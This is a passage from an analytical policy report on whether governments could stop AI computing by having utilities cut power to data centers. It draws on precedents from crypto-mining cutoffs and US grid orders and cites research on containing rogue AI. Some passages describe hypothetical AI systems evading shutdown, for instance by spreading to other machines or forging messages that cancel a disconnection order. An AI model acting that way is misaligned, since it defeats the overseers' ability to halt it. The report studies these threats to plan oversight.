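Austin Energy, the city-owned utility, also told its biggest customers individually to shut down, including the chip factories of Samsung, NXP and Infineon, and they complied. Samsung's factory took until the end of March to return to nearly normal production, and the company estimated its losses at roughly $300 million. The utility and its customers accepted this expensive shutdown within about a day, but everyone involved could see that the grid was in trouble.

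Disconnecting one data center is simpler than rotating outages among millions of homes, but utilities have practiced it less. They usually shed load by switching off neighborhood circuits, while a gigawatt campus connects to the high-voltage network. Staff who had never planned for such a cut would have to work out which breakers to open and in what order. Texas now requires a procedure for disconnecting new sites of this kind, so its utilities should be quicker than most.

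### China's cutoff of cryptocurrency miners

The closest precedents for cutting power to stop computing come from cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoins. Like AI data centers, these computers use large amounts of electricity.

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council, the national cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provinces with many miners responded at different speeds. In Xinjiang, officials told miners in one industrial zone to shut down on June 9. Sichuan, where miners bought surplus hydroelectric power, moved more slowly. Energy officials there met in early June to discuss the effects of losing these customers. On June 18, the province ordered its power companies to find and cut off miners, including 26 named sites, by June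 20.

Most of the delay in Sichuan came before the power companies had anything to do. The provincial order came four weeks after the national announcement, and the companies carried it out in two days.

Outsiders could measure the effect because the Bitcoin network adjusts itself to the computing power available. On average:

time to solve one puzzle = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ guesses per second

The network aims for one solution every 10 minutes. After every 2,016 solutions, which should take 14 days, it resets the difficulty:

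new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 ÷ days the last 2,016 solutions took

On July 3, 2021, the difficulty fell by 27.9%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history. The previous 2,016 solutions must have taken about 19.4 days instead of 14, so the world's Bitcoin computing had averaged 28% less than in the period before. Four downward adjustments between late May and mid-July cut the difficulty by 45% in total. The estimated weekly average of computing fell even more, by 53% from peak to trough, from about 180 to 85 billion billion guesses a second.

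That is a huge reduction in six or seven weeks, but the power cuts don't account for all of it. Miners had a month's warning, and some switched off and packed their machines before anyone disconnected them.

Many of the machines went abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place, found that between April and August the American share of Bitcoin computing rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Other miners stayed in China and hid. Cambridge's estimate for China fell from 44% in May to zero in July, but was back at 22% in September. The fast recovery suggests that some miners had never stopped and had only disguised their location. By December the network had regained all the computing power it had lost.

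Recovering this way would be much harder for an AI project. Mining machines work independently, so their owners can put them in shipping containers and restart them wherever they find cheap power. A campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips would need another site with a gigawatt of power, suitable cooling and fast links between the chips. Outsiders also couldn't rely on a public measure like Bitcoin's difficulty to estimate how far the project's computing had fallen.

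### Kazakhstan's cutoff

By autumn 2021, Kazakhstan had more cryptocurrency miners than its grid could supply, and its state-controlled grid operator, KEGOC, was rationing their electricity. Around January 21, 2022, KEGOC gave them about three days' notice that it would cut them off completely from January 24 until the end of the month.

The fall in computing is much harder to measure in Kazakhstan than in China. The drop of about 12% in the world's Bitcoin computing that accounts of that month often mention came on January 5, when the Kazakh government shut down the internet during violent protests. The machines had electricity but couldn't send in their answers. No similar drop in the worldwide total followed the power cut on January 24. Kazakhstan had only about 13% of the world's Bitcoin computing that month, by Cambridge's estimate, and rationing had already switched off some machines.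 A blackout across Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on January 25 makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the power cut.

Over the next two months the authorities closed more than 100 mining operations. Some miners moved their machines to the US or Russia, while others stayed and looked for imported power.

The cases in both countries suggest that power companies will cut off computing when their government tells them to, and the reason is not always a shortage of electricity. China's government cited financial risk for its national campaign. But the companies had little reason to resist, since the state controlled most of them and the cryptocurrency miners had few powerful allies. A leading AI project, by contrast, might have the president's support and several ministries as customers.

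### How the US has used its authority over data centers

The Department of Energy's 2026 orders, which let PJM move data centers onto backup generators, are the nearest American test. On July 2, demand reached a preliminary record of about 168,000 MW, above PJM's forecast peak of 162,860 MW. Conditions that evening "nearly compelled" PJM to direct the switch, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). PJM warned data centers to be ready within 15 minutes, but never told them to switch.

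The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central US, received similar authority. By late July neither it nor PJM had used that authority, according to both operators' accounts in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian). In mid-October the department issued PJM's ninth such order of the year. Souder (2026), who runs PJM's system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM had still not used the authority.

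PJM's emergency order for November 18 to December 31 covers one unit of a Maryland power plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026). Nobody had reported a directed switch in PJM's region by early December.

Florida may be an exception. The American Public Power Association (2026) says that backup generation ran there under three federal orders during unusually cold weather in February. Data centers' generators could have been included, but this is weak evidence about large AI sites, few of which are in Florida.

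PJM may use the power only as a last resort, and it never reached that point, so the lack of use doesn't mean that anyone refused. PJM preferred to pay customers who volunteered to use less electricity. It called on this arrangement, known as demand response, on nine days in 2026 up to mid-October, compared with only eight days from 2015 to 2024. Its rejected plan for curtailing new data centers would also have paid them, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026).

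Even a successful switch to generators would have shown little about an order to stop computing. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win", because data centers pay something to run their generators but avoid outages and bad publicity. An AI company asked to switch off its chips would not get a similar benefit.

PJM's procedure also relies on a long chain of phone calls. Under its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM would contact the companies that own the transmission lines. Those companies would work with the local distribution companies and electricity suppliers, which would contact the data centers, normally through their usual account representatives. PJM would issue its warning of ordinary blackouts once the transmission companies reported that "efforts have been made to reach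 data centers", so it could issue the warning without knowing whether any generator had started.

Before the May heat wave, PJM (2026) asked for an order expressly stating that utilities could disconnect data centers from grid power, which would make the sites' backup systems start automatically. The July 3 order doesn't expressly say this. It lets PJM call on utilities "as needed", which a cautious utility might not read as sufficient permission, though a bolder one might. An order meant to stop an AI project should name the breakers to open and the company that must open them, because an instruction to "work with" a customer gives everyone involved a reason to wait for someone else.

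### Why a utility might refuse or delay

American utilities generally have a duty to serve. In return for a monopoly in its area, a utility must supply every customer who pays and follows its rules, and it can disconnect a customer only on recognized grounds, such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. The strength of the duty varies. In 2025 a FERC commissioner pointed out that one proposed way of supplying data centers might not work in states where the local utility must serve retail customers, Utility Dive reported. A valid government order should override the duty, but an informal request from an official would not.

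Lost sales would give a utility a fairly weak reason to resist a short cutoff. At an illustrative price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the New Carlisle campus would pay about $2.1 million for a day at full power, and the utility would save much of that by buying or generating less electricity. Some contracts protect the utility further. Since July 2025, AEP's Ohio subsidiary has required new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. A customer would surely dispute the bill, though, if the utility itself had cut the power. A permanent cutoff would be more serious, because the utility could lose some $760 million a year in sales and might have built lines and substations for the campus.

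Liability is a bigger worry. A day of New Carlisle's computing is worth perhaps $39 million, almost 20 times what the electricity costs. If a court later found the order invalid, the AI company could try to recover the lost value from the utility. Many utilities' terms of service exclude liability for interruptions that a public authority orders, but lawyers could dispute whether that covers an invalid order. Texans sued the utilities that carried out the 2021 outages, and the litigation was still before the state's supreme court four years later. The same court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT, the grid operator, had immunity.

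A government could remove most of this fear by promising to cover the utility's losses. At $39 million a day, covering a week of losses would cost at most about $270 million. That is small compared with the harm a government would be trying to prevent if it was ready to shut down a leading AI project.

Utilities would have a better reason to delay if the buildings also housed other services. A fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 shut down 647 public online services. Cutting power to a shared cloud site might stop hospital records systems and emergency dispatch along with the AI. The utility supplies the site as a single large customer, so it can't tell which racks serve a hospital or cut power to just one tenant. The federal orders exempt generators that serve hospitals, 911 centers and water treatment plants, but someone still has to identify those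 generators.

This is less of a problem at sites built for one AI company. Other organizations probably keep few essential systems at New Carlisle, for example, although hospitals and government agencies may use Claude. Regulators could ask every large site to list its critical services in advance. Otherwise, staff might spend the first hours of an emergency calling customers to find out which of these services would lose power.

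A utility would also want to verify that the order was genuine. A forged order to disconnect a gigawatt customer would be an effective attack on the customer and the grid, and an AI system might imitate an official's voice or send a convincing message canceling a real order. The utility could call the official back on a known number within minutes. Deciding whether the official has the legal power to give the order would take longer, especially under a law that nobody has used this way before. The utility could ask a judge to decide, or the AI company could go to court first and ask for a temporary order keeping the power on.

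### Why a utility might obey

Utilities routinely rely on safety judgments from people with the authority to make them. They cut power to burning buildings when firefighters ask, and in many places they won't connect a new building until an inspector approves its wiring. Similarly, a utility wouldn't need to understand AI to act on an order from an official whom the law put in charge of AI emergencies.

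Fear of liability can also push a utility toward cutting power. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing huge claims for wildfires that its lines had started. That October, it shut off power to nearly a million homes and businesses during high winds to avoid starting more fires. If a utility that ignored a valid order shared legal responsibility for harm the AI then caused, its lawyers might recommend cutting the power.

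Governments have had utilities cut off particular customers for reasons unrelated to electricity. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the mayor of Los Angeles authorized the city to disconnect houses that repeatedly held large parties. Two weeks later the utility cut off a house in the Hollywood Hills, and the city did not have to claim that the parties threatened the grid. However, far less was at stake than with an AI campus, and the city owned the utility.

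In a grid emergency, NERC's standards require a utility to follow instructions from its region's reliability coordinator, which is PJM at New Carlisle and ERCOT in Texas. A utility may refuse only if its staff can't physically carry out the instruction or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or legal requirements. Fines for violating NERC's standards can exceed $1 million a day. The Texas precedent is therefore weaker evidence that a utility would obey an order to stop an AI project. The staff who cut off power to millions of people in 2021 were following a mandatory rule they had trained for, and no such rule would support an order against an AI project. A utility might also cite its duty to serve as a legal requirement that it couldn't break.

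Even trained staff with clear authority can act too late. On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern US and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators concluded that operators could have prevented it if they had cut off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. The local utility's alarm software had failed, and its operators didn't realize how much danger the grid was in. Wiener raised the same problem about switching off machines.

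A utility would probably obey a clear order under a law written for AI emergencies, and could do so within about an hour if it had prepared. An improvised order based on a doubtful reading of the law seems likely to be delayed by a day or more, and a court could extend the delay. Even with a delay of several days, cutting the power would work much faster than a chip embargo.

### Whose orders a utility obeys

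A utility's equipment, staff and license are all in one place, and the government there can fine the company, replace its managers or take over its control room. In the US, a utility often answers to a state government before the federal one, because states regulate retail electricity sales. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, for example, approves Indiana Michigan Power's retail rates. If Washington ordered a utility to cut power and its state commission had doubts, the utility would have good reason to ask a court which one to follow.

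PJM can't settle that conflict, because it doesn't choose which customers lose power. Even under its failed plan for data centers, transmission owners and local distributors would have worked with states to decide which ones to cut off, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. An order against one named AI site would have to go directly to the utility.

Foreign ownership doesn't usually change which government a utility obeys. China's State Grid owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippines' transmission network, and Philippine senators have worried that Beijing could use this stake to cut the country's power. The company says Filipinos control the system. If the Philippine government doubted that, it could step in, as Germany did in April 2022 when it took control of Gazprom's German subsidiary after Russia invaded Ukraine. A foreign owner might secretly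 interfere with equipment, but it couldn't lawfully order a disconnection that the host government opposed.

A neighboring country that exports electricity has slightly more leverage. Russia stopped its electricity exports to Finland on May 14, 2022, with about a day's notice. The imports had covered about a tenth of Finland's consumption, and the Finnish grid replaced them. An exporter can stop its sales to a country, but it can't choose which customers there lose power. If the country ran short, its own government would decide whether to cut off the AI data center or other customers.

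Two rivals such as the US and China could agree in advance that each would disconnect its own sites under certain conditions, but each would still depend on the other to give the order.

### An American AI site in Abu Dhabi

A company that builds data centers abroad gives the host country leverage over its computing. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW AI data center in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The campus that includes it could eventually reach 5 GW.

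Abu Dhabi's government controls TAQA, which runs the emirate's electricity network, and owns ADNOC, the national oil and gas company. It could therefore cut off the site's grid power and, if the site had its own gas-fired plant, the plant's fuel. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the UAE's leaders wanted the site shut off, a few people could decide this in a day, and the companies involved would be unlikely to challenge the order in court.

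The American government couldn't give TAQA that order. It could ask the UAE to do so, or act against the American companies and the chips instead:

| Government | Grid power at the site | OpenAI's and Oracle's work there | New chips for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Can order a cut | Can stop work on its territory | Can block imports |
| US | Can only ask | Can order its own companies to stop, if US law allows it | Can refuse export licenses |
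| Any other country | Can only ask | No direct power | Some power if it makes the chips or the machines behind them |

An American order to OpenAI and Oracle could work within hours if they obeyed. But the chips would still be powered and in a building that G42 controls. Refusing export licenses would work as slowly as any other chip embargo.

The UAE might not want to help. The site is central to its plan to become an AI power, and shutting it down on request would show other foreign investors that their computing depended on Washington's approval. The UAE might also cut the electricity for its own reasons, such as a dispute with the US, even when the AI posed no danger.

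The US has the most influence before the chips leave. It could grant export licenses only if the UAE agrees to disconnect the site when both governments, or the US alone, declare an AI emergency. The agreement could name the Emirati official who must act, cover the on-site generators and require regular drills. If the UAE later broke the agreement, the US would have to rely on withholding new chips.

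## What a power cut stops and what it leaves intact

A power cut stops the chips at one site for as long as it lasts. The project keeps its chips, its staff and almost certainly its model. A cut can interrupt a training run that depends on one campus, but it is a poor way to end a service that runs on many sites, and it can't stop an AI system that is already running somewhere else.

### What remains when the power is off

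A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, which stays on storage drives when the power is off, just as photos stay on a switched-off laptop. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion of these numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. At two bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. A leading project normally keeps copies at several sites, both to serve users from those sites and as backups.

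The chips are undamaged, and the researchers still know what they knew the day before.

### Interrupting a training run

OpenAI has recently trained its best models largely in one place. It trained GPT-5.5 at its campus in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. That site was presumably Abilene too, since Epoch AI's records show no chips running at OpenAI's other Texas sites.

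Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus now has the computing power of about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each of its newer chips does the work of a little over two H100s, so a run on 100,000 newer chips would use roughly a quarter of the site. Cutting grid power and any on-site gas power at this one campus could therefore have stopped the largest run OpenAI had attempted.

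When a company says it trained a model at one site, some of the work may still have happened elsewhere. Microsoft points out that training now includes several kinds of work, such as generating artificial data and having the model practice tasks, each with its own hardware needs.

Other runs have clearly used more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 each trained across several data centers, at distances the companies haven't published. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a run between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites can also share a job.

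These runs usually rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites then combine their results before the next step. In the conventional version every site waits for the slowest, so losing one stalls the whole run until engineers restart it without that site. After that, the run continues more slowly:

new time remaining = old time remaining ÷ (1 − share of the run's computing at the lost site)

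If a training run had 60 days left on four equal sites and one lost power, the run would continue on the other three but take 80 days to finish.

Newer methods avoid even the stall. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides a training run among loosely connected groups of chips. In tests, it kept training after losing whole groups and added them back when they recovered. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, 88% of its computing time was useful, compared with 27% for the conventional method. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of ordinary internet speed. That model was much smaller than Behemoth, so the test doesn't show that any leading project trains its biggest models this way.

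Training across many more sites looks feasible. Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread a 10 GW run over 23 sites between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia. The fiber-optic network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers, and the run would take at most 5% longer. The smallest site would have 300 MW, so cutting its power would remove about 3% of the run's computing power.

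Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can find enough power, because splitting a training run across sites adds points of failure and requires permits in more places. Construction plans support this. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice the capacity of any site now running. For the next few years, a government that wants to interrupt a leading training run will probably need to cut power to only one or a few campuses.

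Ordering the utility in Abilene to cut power wouldn't stop OpenAI from resuming the training run elsewhere. OpenAI shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, and Epoch AI puts that site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s. That is enough for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size, provided the companies pushed other work aside and had a recent checkpoint stored outside Abilene. An order forbidding OpenAI to continue the run anywhere would prevent this, if the company obeyed.

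### Ending a service that runs on many sites

Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, as Vox notes. Each site holds working copies of the model, and software sends each user's request to a site with spare capacity. If one site loses power, the requests it was handling fail, and new ones go to the remaining sites, which already have the model. Users then notice a problem only if those sites are too busy, and a company can free up capacity by pausing its research.

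The table shows how widely three developers' computing was spread in November 2026, based on Epoch AI's records and projections published in June. Several sites have more than one user, so some shares are given as ranges. The low end counts all of each shared site as the developer's, and the high end excludes shared sites.

| Developer | Sites | Chip owners | States | Main site's share of computing |
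|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | Amazon, SpaceXAI, Fluidstack | 4 | New Carlisle, 26–46% |
| OpenAI | 5 | Oracle, Microsoft | 5 | Abilene, 40–87% |
| Google | 15 | Google | 9 | Pryor, 14% |

The true shares are probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that its database covers 44% of the world's AI computing, so these developers may well use other sites too.

To shut down Claude by cutting electricity, officials would need to disconnect at least six sites in four states and also stop the gas turbines at Colossus. Shutting down Google's models would take at least fifteen disconnections in nine states. If each disconnection order had an independent 90% chance of working on the first day, all six would work 53% of the time and all fifteen 21% of the time. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one court ruling could block several orders at once, but the chance of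 a complete stop still falls as the number of sites grows.

Cutting power to a developer's sites one after another would shrink its service without ending it. Suppose the developer uses 60% of its computing to serve users and the rest for research. If it lost a site with 40% of the total, it could still serve users as before by giving up the research.

A government that wants to end a service would do better to order the developer to stop offering the model, which takes one order no matter how many sites there are. If the developer refused, officials could turn to the companies that own the chips. Three companies own the chips at Anthropic's sites and two own those at OpenAI's, but Google owns its own, so officials would be dealing with the company that had already refused. Power cuts make sense as a last step, against sites whose owners won't cooperate.

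### Stopping a system that is already elsewhere

A power cut is least useful against an AI system that nobody controls and has spread beyond its original site. In an appendix on emergency shutdowns in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down AI confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward. They think shutting it down would be much harder, and may not be feasible, if it has spread widely to other machines such as personal computers.

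The research organization RAND has looked at what a government could do in that case. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assesses three extreme measures that the US might take alone and quickly against an AI spread around the world:

- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space might disable electronics over large areas. Vermeer finds the effect on computers highly uncertain, the damage to society massive and the risk of nuclear retaliation serious.
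- A shutdown of the global internet would cripple essential services, and it probably wouldn't be complete. At best it would contain the AI without removing it.
- Specialized AI tools could compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these relatively more promising, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

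This is weak evidence about power cuts, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. He mentions them briefly and favorably, writing that if officials can identify specific targets, they might cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse. His findings do show how bad the remaining options are once officials no longer know the targets, which is a strong reason to cut power early if they are going to do it at all.

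Participants in a RAND exercise were similarly pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which people played the president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. They also favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In a real crisis, the AI could spread too far for a local power cut to work while officials argued about who was responsible.

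Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts emergency measures into three classes by severity. Isolating a single data center belongs to the mildest class. The next includes shutting down groups of data centers and parts of the internet. The most severe measures would shut off power and industrial production over wide areas, with catastrophic harm to the public, and Gruetzemacher reserves them for threats that are even worse. He thinks an incident that spreads beyond one data center is unlikely to require shutting down only two or three, because by then many copies of the AI or many cooperating AI systems would probably be involved.

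That makes the timing of a power cut unusually important. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Officials who act on early signs will sometimes disconnect a harmless system, but waiting for proof may take too long.

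### How long the effect lasts

Utility staff can close a breaker to restore power about as quickly as they opened it. A large campus would need to restart its cooling and bring its load back in steps, but its chips could be working again within hours or perhaps a day or two. A cut therefore has to stay in place for as long as the government wants the computing stopped.

The site's reserves also shorten the stop:

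length of the stop = length of the disconnection − time that on-site reserves last

If officials disconnected the first phase of New Carlisle for 72 hours and its generators ran for 35 hours at full output on full tanks, the chips would be idle for only 37 hours. A one-day disconnection might not stop them.

Keeping the power off for months would be difficult. Section 215A orders and Texas disaster declarations expire within weeks, so officials would have to keep renewing them, probably while the company fought them in court. At $39 million a day, New Carlisle would lose about $1.2 billion worth of computing in a month. The owner might also start moving chips to other sites, as Chinese Bitcoin miners did, unless the order forbade it.

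An embargo becomes more effective with time. If it stopped growth at once, the project would have lost as much computing after about three months, relative to its own plans, as it would in a complete two-week blackout. The loss would keep growing without anyone having to renew an order to a utility.

### When a short stop is enough

A government may need to hold the cut only briefly, while it inspects the site, negotiates with the company, secures the weights or gets a lasting court order. Gruetzemacher compares some AI shutdowns to the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which interrupt a runaway process so that people can investigate. He thinks such circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for humans to supervise. The systems can run again once someone has fixed the cause.

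For an AI that works against human control, however, he recommends that officials keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early "essentially resets the clock". A three-day power cut therefore helps little unless officials can make the AI safe in that time.

Inspectors can't test a model on computers that have no power, so they would need to restart a few machines with no outside connection. Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centers might have a "safe mode" for restarting after an incident, so that staff could run checks before returning to normal operation. A government could require this mode in advance. Without it, inspectors might spend much of a short shutdown working out how to examine the system safely.

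A power cut can also be more useful because it is easy to reverse. A company has a reason to negotiate if agreement gets its power back the same day. If the alarm is false, two days without power at New Carlisle would cost about $78 million in lost computing, which is small next to the possible harm from a dangerous AI. Officials may be more willing to act early when they know they can undo a mistake.

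### Other users of the same buildings

A power cut stops all computing at a site, including work for customers who have nothing to do with the danger. An AI campus probably hosts fewer essential services than a shared cloud site, but it often has several users.

According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic shares the Lake Mariner site in New York with the Emirati company G42. If officials cut power to Colossus 2 to stop a SpaceXAI training run, they would also take computing away from Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's main competitors. Anthropic might be the more careful developer, and it would have good grounds to object.

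If each user of a data center had its own building, the utility could cut power to some users and spare the rest. At New Carlisle, AEP planned several links to the customer's equipment, so it might be able to disconnect part of the campus. But the wiring on the customer's side determines which buildings each link supplies. Regulators could require shared sites to keep users on separate circuits and to give the utility an up-to-date plan of those circuits.

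Warning the other users first would let them move their work, but the warning would probably reach the project too. A few hours' notice might be acceptable for a dangerous training run, because it can't finish in that time. If officials feared that an AI was about to spread to other computers, they would have to cut the power without warning and compensate the other users afterward.
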